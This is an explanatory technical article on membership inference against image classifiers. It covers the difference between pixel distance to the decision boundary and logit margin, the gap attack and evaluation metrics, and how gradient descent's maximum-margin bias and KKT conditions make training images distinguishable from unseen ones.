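# Membership inference against image classifiers from distance to the decision boundary

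## Membership inference and the two meanings of distance

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record was in a machine learning model's training data. For an image classifier, which gives each image one label from a fixed list, one clue is how much an image has to change before its label changes. Images from the training set (members) typically need a larger change than images from outside it (non-members), as *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) reports from direct measurements.

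Researchers state the problem as a game between a challenger and an attacker. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues set out an early form in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), and Carlini, Chien and colleagues use a close variant in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021). The challenger draws a training set at random from a population of labelled images, trains a model on it, and flips a coin to decide whether to send the attacker an image from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker also receives the image's true label, queries the model, and guesses whether the image was a member of the training set. Blind guessing wins half the time. Both kinds of image have to come from the same population because otherwise an attacker could win without learning anything from the model, for example by noticing that the members came from a different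 hospital.

Correctly guessing that someone's record was in a training set can harm them if everyone in the set shares a sensitive trait. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, point to a published model that uses routine blood tests to predict how well immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Anyone who can show that a named person's record helped to train that model has shown that the person has cancer. If the training set was drawn from the general population, membership may reveal nothing that matters. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, argue that published attacks are mostly weak threats under realistic conditions, because a serious threat requires a nearly certain inference and an attacker whose prior knowledge of the victim is plausible.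 They accept that membership alone can violate privacy when the whole training set comes from a sensitive setting such as an addiction clinic.

### Scores, boundaries and overfitting

A neural network classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. Most classifiers then convert the logits into the model's confidence in each class with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. The confidences are therefore positive and add up to 1. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 become confidences of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

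An image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, so colour images of 32 by 32 pixels lie in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, each with one label. The decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted class changes, and the two highest logits are equal at these points.

A model overfits when it does much better on its training images than on new images from the same population. Some drop in accuracy is normal, and Jebreel and colleagues count a model as not overfitted if the drop is no more than ten percentage points, a limit they regard as permissive.

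### Pixel distance and logit margin

Papers in this area use "distance" and "margin" for two different quantities. Boundary distance is the size of the smallest change to an image's pixels that changes its predicted label, usually measured in the Euclidean (L2) norm, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The logit margin is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit of any other class. For the logits above, it is 2 if the first class is the true one. A single pass through the network gives the logit margin. Computing the exact boundary distance is infeasible for deep networks, so researchers search for a nearby image with a different label and measure its distance from the original. This measured distance is always equal to or larger than the true boundary distance.

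Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, warn that the two margins are "very different" despite their similar names. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) adds a third use of the word, for distances inside the network's hidden layers. These meanings are easy to confuse. Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran (2024), in *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks*, prove that for certain small networks that have reached a maximum-margin solution, all training points lie "on the margin" with high probability and fresh points do not. Their margin is a value of the network's output. Training points have outputs of exactly that size, while fresh points have outputs much closer to zero, where the two classes tie. A point "on the margin" is therefore not on the decision boundary, and the theorem does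 not measure distance in pixels.

For one simple kind of model the distinction hardly matters. Logistic regression with two classes computes the number w·x + b, where x is the list of pixel values, w a list of weights and b a constant, and converts it into a confidence with the function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). Its decision boundary is the flat surface where w·x + b = 0. The shortest path from x to that surface runs along the direction of w, and a step of length t along it changes the score by t‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The step that brings the score to zero therefore gives

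signed distance = (w·x + b) / ‖w‖,

with the sign showing on which side of the boundary x lies.

A linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5 has ‖w‖ = 5. The point (1, 1) has a score of 2, a distance of 0.4 and a confidence of 0.88. The point (2, 1) has a score of 5, a distance of 1 and a confidence of 0.993. Distance and confidence both increase with the score, so they rank all points the same way, and anyone who knows ‖w‖ can compute either from the other. This holds only within one model, because doubling w and b raises the confidence at (1, 1) to 0.98 without changing any distance.

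Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, start from this identity and conjecture that the relationship persists in deep networks, on the ground that such networks behave almost linearly close to the data. The corresponding calculation treats the network as if it were linear around the image. Write m(x) for the logit margin against one rival class, and ∇m(x) for its gradient, which records how fast the margin changes as each pixel changes. A short step can lower the margin by about its own length times ‖∇m(x)‖, so the distance to a tie is roughly

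d(x) ≈ m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖.

Elsayed and colleagues derive this formula, along with versions for other norms, and show that it agrees with the classical margin for linear classifiers. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) uses a signed version, in which an image on the wrong side of the boundary has a negative distance.

Logit margin and estimated pixel distance can rank images differently in a deep network because the gradient norm in the denominator varies from image to image. In logistic regression, the denominator is ‖w‖ for every image. Suppose one image has a margin of 6 and a gradient norm of 12, and another has a margin of 4 and a gradient norm of 4. The first has the larger margin but the smaller estimated distance, 0.5 against 1. The rival class can differ too, since the class with the second-highest logit need not be the one whose region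 is closest. The distance estimate also becomes less reliable the farther away the boundary is, because the formula extrapolates along a straight line.

A Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the margin m(x) can change per unit of pixel change, partly links the margin to the boundary distance. The distance is at least m(x)/L, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) sets out. Because this is only a lower bound, an image with a larger margin can still be closer to the boundary than one with a smaller margin, as Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues point out in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024).

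They also measured how often the rankings agree, on 10,000 test images for each of some thirty classifiers of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They used the Kendall rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of images and −1 when they disagree on every pair. The values ran from 0.28 to 0.85, and all but two were 0.68 or higher. Those two belong to models whose training directly enlarged the pixel distance. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.85 means that the rankings agree on about 92 pairs in 100, and 0.28 means 64 in 100. These figures may well not carry over to the ordinary classifiers that Choquette-Choo and colleagues attacked, because all of the classifiers here had special training to resist small malicious changes, and the distances used the L∞ norm (the largest change to any one pixel) instead of L2.

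### What the attacker can observe

The outputs that the model's owner exposes determine which of the two quantities an attacker can obtain. With label-only access, the attacker sees just the predicted class and cannot read the logit margin, but can still estimate boundary distance by submitting altered copies of the image and checking whether the label changes. Choquette-Choo and colleagues note that any usable classifier reveals at least its predicted labels, if only through the actions of a larger system that contains it.

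With score access the attacker also receives the confidences. From the full list, the attacker can compute the logit margin exactly, because the logarithm of the ratio of two softmax confidences equals the difference between their logits (in the earlier example, ln(0.844/0.114) is 2). With white-box access the attacker has the weights, and so can compute the gradients and anything else that depends on the network. "Black-box" usually covers both label-only and score access. Smorodinsky and colleagues assume white-box access in their theorem but remark that their membership test needs only the network's output value, so score access is enough.

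An attacker who measures a distance of 0.8 needs a way to tell whether that is large. The usual way is to train reference models, also known as shadow models, which imitate the target. The attacker chooses their training data and so knows which images are members. The attacker then finds the distance threshold that best separates members from non-members on the reference models and applies it to the target. According to Knolle and colleagues, the reference models should ideally resemble the target in architecture and training data, but they need not. Jebreel and colleagues rate any attack that needs two or more extra models as high-cost.

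### The gap attack

The cheapest attack uses neither distances nor reference models. It calls every correctly classified image a member and every misclassified image a non-member. Choquette-Choo and colleagues, who credit it to Yeom and colleagues, call it the gap attack. When half of the images are members, the attack is right about the members that the model classifies correctly and about the non-members that it gets wrong. Its accuracy is therefore

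½ × train accuracy + ½ × (1 − test accuracy) = 1/2 + (train accuracy − test accuracy)/2.

*Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban, 2026) reports an 18-layer network that reached 100% accuracy on its training images and 76.55% on other images. The gap attack would be right 61.7% of the time against this network. When the training images were randomly cropped, flipped and otherwise altered, the same architecture reached 94.94% on training images and 89.15% on others, and the gap attack would be right 52.9% of the time.

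The gap attack uses only the side of the boundary on which an image lies. Choquette-Choo and colleagues assign misclassified images a distance of zero, which makes the gap attack a distance attack with its threshold at zero, so any more elaborate distance attack has to beat it. On CIFAR-100, their boundary-distance attack was right 88.0% of the time. The gap attack was right 83.5% of the time on the same model, so knowing how far each image lay from the boundary added 4.5 points. By the formula, the gap attack's score means that the model's train and test accuracy differed by 67 percentage points.

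A small generalisation gap does not prove that a model is safe from membership inference, because overfitting is sufficient for the attack but not necessary. Yeom and colleagues constructed a training procedure that plants membership information in the model's answers to secret queries, and the resulting model generalises almost as well as it would without the planted information.

### Measuring success

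The percentages so far are balanced accuracies, meaning the share of correct guesses when members and non-members are equally numerous. Most attacks give each image a score, such as its distance, and use a threshold to turn the score into a yes or no. Each threshold has a true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members that the attack flags, and a false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members that it flags. The AUC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, summarises all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5. TPR at low FPR uses a single strict threshold instead. At an FPR of 0.1%, it is the share of members the attack finds while flagging one non-member in a thousand.

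Carlini and colleagues argue that average measures make weak attacks look better than they are. They tested a simple attack that treats high confidence in the true class as a sign of membership, against a CIFAR-10 model with 92% test accuracy. The attack's balanced accuracy was 60%. Yet only 48% of the images in the top 1% by confidence were members, while all of those in the bottom 1% were non-members. The attack was good at recognising non-members, but at an FPR of 0.1% it found no members. Boundary distance can have the same problem, since an easy image can lie far from the boundary whether or not the model trained on it. The gap attack cannot be made stricter, because its FPR is always the model's test accuracy. Against the first network of Rahmani and colleagues, it would wrongly flag 76.55% of non-members.

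Average accuracy can also hide a strong attack. Carlini and colleagues imagine one attack that is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy.

*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends balanced accuracy where a false alarm and a missed member are about equally harmful, and TPR at low FPR for privacy audits. An auditor needs reliable positive findings, and *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) points out that an attack with satisfactory average discrimination can still fail in an audit if most of its positive findings lack support, which happens easily when members are rare among the images tested.

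Pooling results across patients can hide those most vulnerable to the attack, even at a strict threshold. For each of seven medical datasets, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on random subsets of the patients and computed a separate AUC for every record, comparing the models that had trained on it with those that had not. The attack was almost perfect for a small group of patients, while the pooled AUC stayed near chance. Pooled results at a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 did not adequately reveal those patients either.

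## Why training moves examples away from the boundary

Gradient descent trains a classifier in many small steps. Each step changes the weights in the direction that most quickly lowers the loss, a penalty for poor predictions on the training images. Standard losses still penalise images the model already classifies correctly, so training keeps increasing their margins.

### The push from the loss

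The simplest case has two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. The network has a single output Φ(θ; x), where θ is the list of all its weights, and the sign of the output is the predicted class. An example's margin is z = y·Φ(θ; x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss for one example is log(1 + e^−z), and its slope gives the force with which training pushes the margin up:

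push = 1/(1 + e^z).

The push is 0.88 for a misclassified example with a margin of −2, 0.5 for an example on the decision boundary, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once the margin is well above zero, the push is close to e^−z, so each further unit of margin divides it by about 2.7. The push is therefore largest for examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

In logistic regression without the constant b, one step of size η on a single example changes w by η × push × yx. This raises the example's own margin by η × push × ‖x‖². The margin of another image x′ with label y′ changes by η × push × yy′(x·x′). If the two images have the same norm, this change never exceeds the example's own gain, and it can be negative. Training takes steps on every member, but an unseen image's margin changes only through steps taken on other images.

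The push never reaches zero, because e^z is finite for any finite margin. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied what this means for linear classifiers when a flat boundary can separate the training data perfectly. No finite weights minimise the loss on such data, so gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit. Most of this growth only raises the confidences, because the boundary moves only when the direction of w changes.

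The direction of the weights changes as they grow, because larger weights magnify the differences between pushes. Suppose two examples have margins of 1 and 2. The closer one gets about twice the push of the other. If the weights grow tenfold, the margins become 10 and 20, and the closer example gets about 22,000 times the push. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margin, known as support vectors, have any noticeable effect on the direction. Soudry and colleagues proved that the direction converges to the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given length. The convergence is very slow. After t steps the loss is of order 1/t, but the smallest margin falls short of its maximum by an amount of order 1/log t. Halving that gap requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

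### The maximum-margin theorem

A similar result holds for deep networks if they are homogeneous. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L, for every input:

Φ(cθ; x) = c^L · Φ(θ; x).

ReLU networks, whose units replace negative numbers with zero, have this property when they have no bias terms (the constants added within each layer), and L is then the number of layers. Bias terms in the first layer preserve the property because they scale together with that layer's weights. In a homogeneous network, as in a linear one, changing only the length of θ does not change the predicted classes. Networks whose weights differ in length can be compared by their normalised margin, which is the minimum margin over the training set divided by ‖θ‖^L.

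The theorem concerns gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It applies from the moment when the total logistic loss over the training set falls below ln 2, or about 0.69. A single example with a margin of zero or less would already cost that much, so by then the network must classify every training example correctly. From there on, the direction θ/‖θ‖ converges to the direction of a KKT point of this problem:

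minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i·Φ(θ; x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

If a homogeneous network classifies every example correctly, its weights can be rescaled so that its minimum margin is exactly 1. Maximising the normalised margin is therefore equivalent to finding the weights with the smallest norm that give every example a margin of at least 1.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, showed that a smoothed version of the normalised margin never falls once the loss is below the threshold, and that any direction the weights approach again and again is that of a KKT point. They did not show that the weights settle on one direction, and they constructed a smooth homogeneous function for which the direction of the weights circles forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved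 that the direction does converge for homogeneous networks made from the usual kinds of layer. The margin of each training example, divided by ‖θ‖^L, therefore also converges.

### The KKT conditions and the coefficients

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions are the first-order conditions for the solution of a problem with constraints, much as a zero slope is for a problem without them. They attach a coefficient λ_i to each training example:

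| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | y_i·Φ(θ; x_i) ≥ 1 | Every training example has a margin of at least 1. |
| Stationarity | θ = Σ λ_i·y_i·∇_θΦ(θ; x_i) | The weights are a weighted sum of the examples' margin gradients. |
| Non-negativity | λ_i ≥ 0 | No example enters the sum with a negative coefficient. |
| Complementary slackness | λ_i = 0 if y_i·Φ(θ; x_i) > 1 | An example beyond the minimum margin has no coefficient. |

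The gradient ∇_θ measures how the margin changes with each weight, not with each pixel as in the distance formula. A trained network matches a KKT point only in direction, so its minimum margin will be some other positive number m. Smorodinsky and colleagues therefore write the conditions with m in place of 1.

In a linear model, an example's margin gradient is yx, which stays the same throughout training. Each step adds a multiple of this gradient to the weights, so the final weights are the initial weights plus the sum of every example's gradient times its total multiplier. As the weights grow, the initial weights become negligible, and λ is the example's total multiplier up to a common scale. In a deep network, the margin gradients change during training, so the coefficients on the final gradients are no longer simply the totals of past multipliers.

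The norm of the weights also determines the sum of the coefficients. In a homogeneous network, the inner product of θ with the gradient of an example's margin is L times that margin. Taking the inner product of the stationarity condition with θ therefore gives ‖θ‖² = L·Σλ_i when the minimum margin is 1. For a given ‖θ‖, the average coefficient is smaller when more examples share the minimum margin.

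With more than two classes, the constraint is that the true class's logit exceeds every other logit by at least 1, and each pair of an image and an incorrect class has its own coefficient. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) simplifies this by keeping only the incorrect class with the highest logit, so each image has one coefficient, which multiplies the gradient of its logit margin. The attack estimates these coefficients for a pool of candidate images and treats large ones as signs of membership.

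Satisfying the KKT conditions guarantees the largest possible margin for linear models, but not for deep homogeneous networks. Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct such networks in which gradient descent ends at a KKT point with a smaller margin. This matters less for membership inference, because the weights are a sum over training examples at every KKT point.

### A three-point example

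Take a linear classifier w·x + b and three training examples: positives at (1, 0) and (3, 0), and a negative at (−1, 0). With w = (w₁, w₂), the constraints are

w₁ + b ≥ 1, 3w₁ + b ≥ 1 and w₁ − b ≥ 1.

Adding the constraints for (1, 0) and (−1, 0) gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the shortest solution is w = (1, 0) with b = 0. The boundary is the vertical line through the origin.

| Training example | Label | Margin | Distance from boundary | λ |
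|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | + | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (3, 0) | + | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | − | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

To check the coefficients, write each margin gradient as its derivatives with respect to w₁, w₂ and b. They are (1, 0, 1) for the near positive, (3, 0, 1) for the far positive and (1, 0, −1) for the negative. Half of the near positive's gradient plus half of the negative's gives (1, 0, 0), which is exactly the solution. The far positive has a margin above 1, so its coefficient must be zero. (Without b in the model, the conditions would only require the other two coefficients to add up to 1. Coefficients are not always unique.)

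The far member, (3, 0), has the greatest distance from the boundary and a coefficient of zero, while the two near members have the smallest distance and the only nonzero coefficients. An attacker who looks for large distances would pick out (3, 0), and one who looks for large coefficients would pick out the two near members.

The far example does matter early in training. With b held at 0, it supplies 60% of the total gradient for w₁ when w is zero, because all three examples then have the same push and its gradient is three times as long as each of the others. Its share falls to 3% at w = (2, 0) and to less than 0.01% at w = (5, 0).

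Removing (3, 0) from the training set would not change the maximum-margin solution, and the point would still lie at a distance of 3. So in the limit of infinite training, its large distance is no evidence that it was a member. After any finite amount of training, the weights may still depend on it. A deep network can also have many KKT points, and an example with λ = 0 may have influenced which one training reached.

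### Margin growth and pixel distance

For a linear classifier without the bias term b, the normalised margin is the distance from the boundary to the closest training example, and gradient descent maximises that distance. In a deep network, the margin is normalised by dividing by ‖θ‖^L, which depends on the size of the weights, whereas pixel distance depends on how fast the output changes as the pixels change. The theorem guarantees only that the normalised margin grows. The boundary distance may not grow with it, because the Lipschitz bound relating the two depends on the Lipschitz constant of the network with its weights rescaled to length 1, and that constant can also increase during training.

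Lyu and Li measured the normalised margin and the distance to the boundary on a small convolutional network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They removed all bias terms except those in the first layer, and raised the learning rate as the loss fell to speed up the slow late phase. Between epochs 38 and 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), the normalised margin grew about 21-fold, although training accuracy stayed at 100%. Boundary distances also grew, but from epoch 935 to the end they increased only slightly, and at some distances not at all, while the normalised margin rose 2.6-fold. Distances grew for test images as well, so longer training can move the boundary away from members without making them easier to tell from non-members.

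Other measurements show the opposite trend. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) tracked the average boundary distance of training and test images during training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The average jumped after the first epoch and then declined, even late in training when error rates were already low. They found no significant difference in distance between training and test images. They considered overfitting and insufficient network capacity as explanations, but neither fits well. Overfitting would have raised the test error, which was still falling while the distance shrank. Insufficient capacity is also unlikely, because the same architectures kept their distances fairly high when the training set included maliciously altered images.

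This is consistent with the theorem. Under the previous section's approximation, distance ≈ margin / gradient norm, the distance can shrink while the margin rises if the gradient norm grows by a larger factor than the margin. But it is evidence against the simple picture in which training pushes the boundary away from each member in pixel space. A distance attack can still work if the boundary approaches members less than it approaches other images, but the push on the margin alone does not guarantee this.

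Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, derive how fast the boundary moves relative to one image. Let x̂ be the boundary point closest to the image, m the logit margin and θ′ the rate at which the weights are changing. In Euclidean distance, the speed is

speed = ∇_θm(x̂)·θ′ / ‖∇_x m(x̂)‖,

where a positive value means that the boundary is moving away. The loss pushes up the margin at the training image, but this formula depends on the margin at x̂. A step moves the boundary away only if it also raises the true class's lead there. In a linear model with a fixed b the two usually go together. In a deep network they can come apart, and a step that helps one image may also bring the boundary closer to another.

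Xu and colleagues observed this in adversarial training, which trains a model on copies of its images altered to cause errors. They took two partly trained CIFAR-10 models, updated each once on a batch of images, and computed the boundary's speed relative to each correctly classified image in that batch. They measured distance as the largest change to any pixel. Among images closer to the boundary than the size of the alterations used in training, the boundary moved towards 28.8% of them in one model and 29.4% in the other.

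### Where real image models depart from the theorem

The theorem assumes that the network fits its training set perfectly. Smorodinsky and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that privacy matters mainly for useful networks whose training has succeeded. But useful networks do not always fit perfectly. Of the two networks that Rahmani and colleagues trained, the one that did better on new images still misclassified some of its training images. If any training image is misclassified, no rescaling of the weights can give every example a margin of 1, so the maximum-margin problem does not apply to those weights.

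Training also has to last long enough for the direction of the weights to settle. Lyu and Li prove that the length of the weights grows only like (log t)^(1/L). In a four-layer network, doubling the length takes a sixteenfold increase in log t, so the initial weights can remain a noticeable part of θ for a very long time. In practice, the direction may settle somewhat sooner than these rates suggest. Ji and Telgarsky plotted the normalised margins of CIFAR training images for a homogeneous version of AlexNet and for a standard DenseNet, which the theorem does not cover. The curves levelled off for both networks.

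Most modern image classifiers are not homogeneous. Bias terms beyond the first layer break homogeneity, as do the skip connections of residual networks (ResNets), which add a layer's input to its output. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to nearly homogeneous networks, meaning those whose deviation from homogeneity grows more slowly than their output as the weights grow. This condition allows bias terms, skip connections and several smooth alternatives to ReLU, so it covers ResNets without batch normalisation. Once the training loss falls below a stricter threshold, which depends on how far the network is from homogeneous, the normalised margin increases almost steadily and the weights converge in direction. The limit satisfies the KKT conditions for a simplified network that keeps only the fastest-growing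 part of the output. This last result also requires the output to vary smoothly with the weights, which excludes plain ReLU networks.

That result does not cover batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using their average and spread over a batch of images. Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022), in *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, cover it by allowing different weights to scale at different rates. They assume that the suitably rescaled weights converge. In their version of the problem, the quantity to minimise includes only some of the weights, which for ResNet-18 are the weights and biases of the last layer. The stationarity condition then expresses only the last layer as a weighted sum of margin gradients. For all earlier layers, this sum must equal zero, so it does not give their weights.

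Batch normalisation can also change which examples lie on the margin. In *The Implicit Bias of Batch Normalization in Linear Models*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2023) proved that a linear classifier with batch normalisation ends up giving every training example the same margin, if some choice of weights can do so. Such weights usually exist when there are at least as many pixels as examples. All members then lie at the same distance from the boundary, and complementary slackness no longer forces any coefficient to zero. No such weights exist for the three-point example, because (3, 0) scores higher than (1, 0) when w₁ is positive.

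The choice of optimiser also matters. Many models are trained with Adam, which adapts the step size separately for each weight. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that Adam also leads to KKT points, but of a problem that measures the weights by their largest absolute value instead of their Euclidean length. They assume a decaying learning rate, a smooth homogeneous network and weights that converge in direction. Under this measure, the sum of margin gradients has non-zero entries only for weights with the largest absolute value. An attacker who tried to rebuild all the weights of a model at Adam's limit from such a sum would therefore be solving the wrong equation.

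Weight decay, a common addition to the loss that penalises large weights, is a milder departure. The theorem assumes training without it, but Golbari and colleagues show that it leads to the same final equations. The stationarity condition is in fact easier to derive in this case. If the penalty is (μ/2)‖θ‖², then at a minimum the pull towards zero balances the pushes from the examples, so that

θ = Σ λ_i·y_i·∇_θΦ(θ; x_i), with λ_i = push_i/μ.

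This requires only that training has reached a point where the total gradient is zero. The model need not be homogeneous or fit the training data perfectly. The coefficients now decrease smoothly as the margin grows instead of dropping to zero. In the three-point example with μ = 0.01, the weights stop growing near w = (3.9, 0), and the far example's coefficient is about 1/2,500 of each of the others. A training image that the model still misclassifies has a larger coefficient than any image it classifies correctly, although a distance attack would assign the misclassified image a distance of zero.

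## Why unseen images tend to lie closer to the boundary

The effect of membership is clearest when the training images have nothing in common. Take n training inputs x_1, …, x_n, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another (an orthonormal set), with labels y_i of +1 or −1. Among linear classifiers without a bias term, the one with the shortest weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1 is

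w = Σ y_i·x_i.

Taking the inner product with x_j removes every term except the j-th, so w·x_j = y_j and every margin is exactly 1. No shorter w gives every member a margin of at least 1, because that requires a component of size at least 1 along each of n perpendicular directions, and thus a length of at least √n. Every member lies at a distance of 1/√n from the boundary. A new input perpendicular to all the members has a score of zero, so it lies on the boundary.

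Every coefficient λ in this example is 1, so every member is a support vector. This is normal in linear models with enough dimensions. According to *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (2020), roughly n log n dimensions are enough for all n examples to become support vectors with high probability, if the features are independent and Gaussian. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, prove that the number of dimensions must grow faster than the number of examples for this to happen. Raw photographs have far fewer dimensions than this. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so n log n is about 540,000, but each image has only 3,072 pixel values.

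Real images also resemble one another. In the orthonormal example, an unseen image's margin increases with each training image it resembles from its own class and decreases with each one it resembles from the other class. The table shows four cases for an unseen image of length 1. "Overlap" means the unseen image's inner product with a training image.

| Unseen image | Margin while unseen | Margin after joining the training set |
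|---|---|---|
| No overlap with any training image | 0 | 1 |
| Overlap of 0.5 with one image of its own class | 0.5 | 1 |
| Overlap of 0.5 with one image of the other class | −0.5 | 1 |
| Overlap of 0.3 with each of five images of its own class | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The last column follows from the constraints. An image with a margin below 1 violates its constraint when it joins the training set, so the solution must change to make the margin exactly 1. An image that already has a margin of 1 or more doesn't change the solution. The last image in the table lies 50% farther from the boundary than any member, although the classifier has never trained on it. Adding such an easy image to the training set would not affect its distance from the boundary. Membership has the largest effect on images that a classifier trained on the other images would get wrong.

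### A theorem for two-layer networks

Smorodinsky and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units,

Φ(θ; x) = Σ v_j·max(0, w_j·x + b_j).

The first assumption is that the weights satisfy the KKT conditions of the maximum-margin problem, with minimum margin m. The second is that points from the population are nearly at right angles to one another, though their labels can be arbitrary. With n training points in d dimensions, the squared length of each point must be at least of order d, and n times the inner product of two points must be much smaller than d, both with high probability. Several standard distributions meet this condition when d is large enough, including the uniform distribution on a sphere of radius √d, if n grows more slowly than √d/log d, and mixtures of Gaussian clusters, if their centres are not too far from the origin.

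Under these assumptions, |Φ(θ; x)| equals m at every training point with high probability. At a fresh point, it is at most of order

m × nδ/Δ,

where δ is the largest inner product (in absolute value) between two different points, and Δ is the smallest squared length of a training point. The fraction nδ/Δ tends to zero as d grows.

The proof starts from the stationarity condition, which makes each hidden unit's input weights a weighted sum of the training points x_i. The output at a point x is then a weighted combination of the terms x_i·x + 1. At a training point x_k, one of these terms is ‖x_k‖² + 1, which is very large, while at an unseen point every term is small.

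The difficulty is that n small terms could still add up to a large output if some of their weights were huge. To rule this out, the proof looks at the example with the largest total weight, α (counting hidden units with positive and negative output weights separately). This example has a positive coefficient, so complementary slackness fixes its margin at exactly m. Its own term contributes at least α(Δ + 1). No other example has a larger weight, so together the others can cancel at most 2α(n − 1)(δ + 1). Therefore

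α ≤ m / (Δ + 1 − 2(n − 1)(δ + 1)).

A matching lower bound shows that every training point has a positive coefficient and therefore lies on the margin. At an unseen point, the output is at most 2n(δ + 1)α if δ also bounds that point's inner products with the training points.

These formulas show how many dimensions the guarantee needs. Two random Gaussian points in d dimensions typically have an inner product of about √d, so 4√d is a reasonable allowance for the largest one. With 20 training points, the bound on a fresh point's output is 0.19m in a million dimensions, but in 10,000 dimensions the denominator is negative and the formula gives no bound. Smorodinsky and colleagues put the minimum at about n² dimensions, which would be 2.5 billion for 50,000 images. Natural images also aren't close to orthogonal, since pictures of the same kind of object look alike.

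An attacker who knows m can call a point a member if its output is close to m, because outputs on fresh points fall below m/2 once d is large enough. An attacker who doesn't know m can find it from a short list of candidates that includes at least one member, since the largest output on the list equals m with high probability. Rough limits on m can also be enough. If m lies between a constant C and a slowly growing function t(d), and the points are closer to right angles by a further factor of t(d), then members' outputs exceed C while outputs on fresh points tend to zero. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that such limits usually hold. A very small m would mean a high training loss, and training practically stops before m becomes very large because the gradient shrinks like e^−m.

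Real training never reaches a KKT point exactly. If the weights are within a distance ε of one, each output differs from its value there by at most L(x)·ε, where L(x) is on the order of the weights' length times (1 + ‖x‖). If fresh points would have outputs of at most 0.2m at the KKT point, members still have larger outputs than fresh points as long as L(x)·ε is below 0.4m. L(x) grows with ‖x‖, which is about √d here, so the weights may have to be very close to the KKT point in high dimensions.

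### Simulations outside the theorem's conditions

Smorodinsky and colleagues also tested the prediction in far fewer dimensions than the theorem requires. They drew 20 training points and 5,000 test points from two Gaussian clusters centred at +1 and −1 on the first axis, and trained a network with 10,000 hidden neurons until it was close to a KKT point. They repeated this 10 times at various dimensions between 1 and 1,000. Nearly all test points had outputs below the minimum margin at dimension 100, and about 80% did at dimension 20. By definition, no correctly classified training point has an output below that margin, so an attacker who flagged everything at or above it would find all the members, with a false-positive rate of about 20% at dimension 20.

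The paper reports a training accuracy of 100% and a test accuracy of at least 85% for all these experiments. The test accuracy does not fit the clusters as described, because they overlap so much that even the best possible classifier would be right only 84.1% of the time if each point's label is the cluster it came from. The theorem holds for any labels, so this discrepancy casts doubt on how useful the networks were, but not on how well their outputs identified members.

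In another test at dimension 500, the share of training points within 10% of the margin rose during training. The share of test points at or above the margin fell almost to zero after relatively few epochs, well before the network had converged. The same two trends appeared on MNIST digits as the researchers enlarged the images, for both a fully connected and a convolutional network.

*Notes on Margin Training and Margin p-Values for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2019) reports a similar pattern in photographs. An 18-layer residual network was trained on CIFAR-10 with a method that aims for a chosen logit margin, here 50. Many test images had smaller margins, some of them negative. Unlike the theorem's fresh points, the test images did not all have outputs near zero. The network classified about 85% of them correctly, which was possible only because they shared features with the training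 images.

### Hard images and easy images

If many training images resemble an unseen image, training on them raises its margin too. A hard unseen image may resemble few training images, or may look more like another class, and the model has not trained on the image itself to make up for this.

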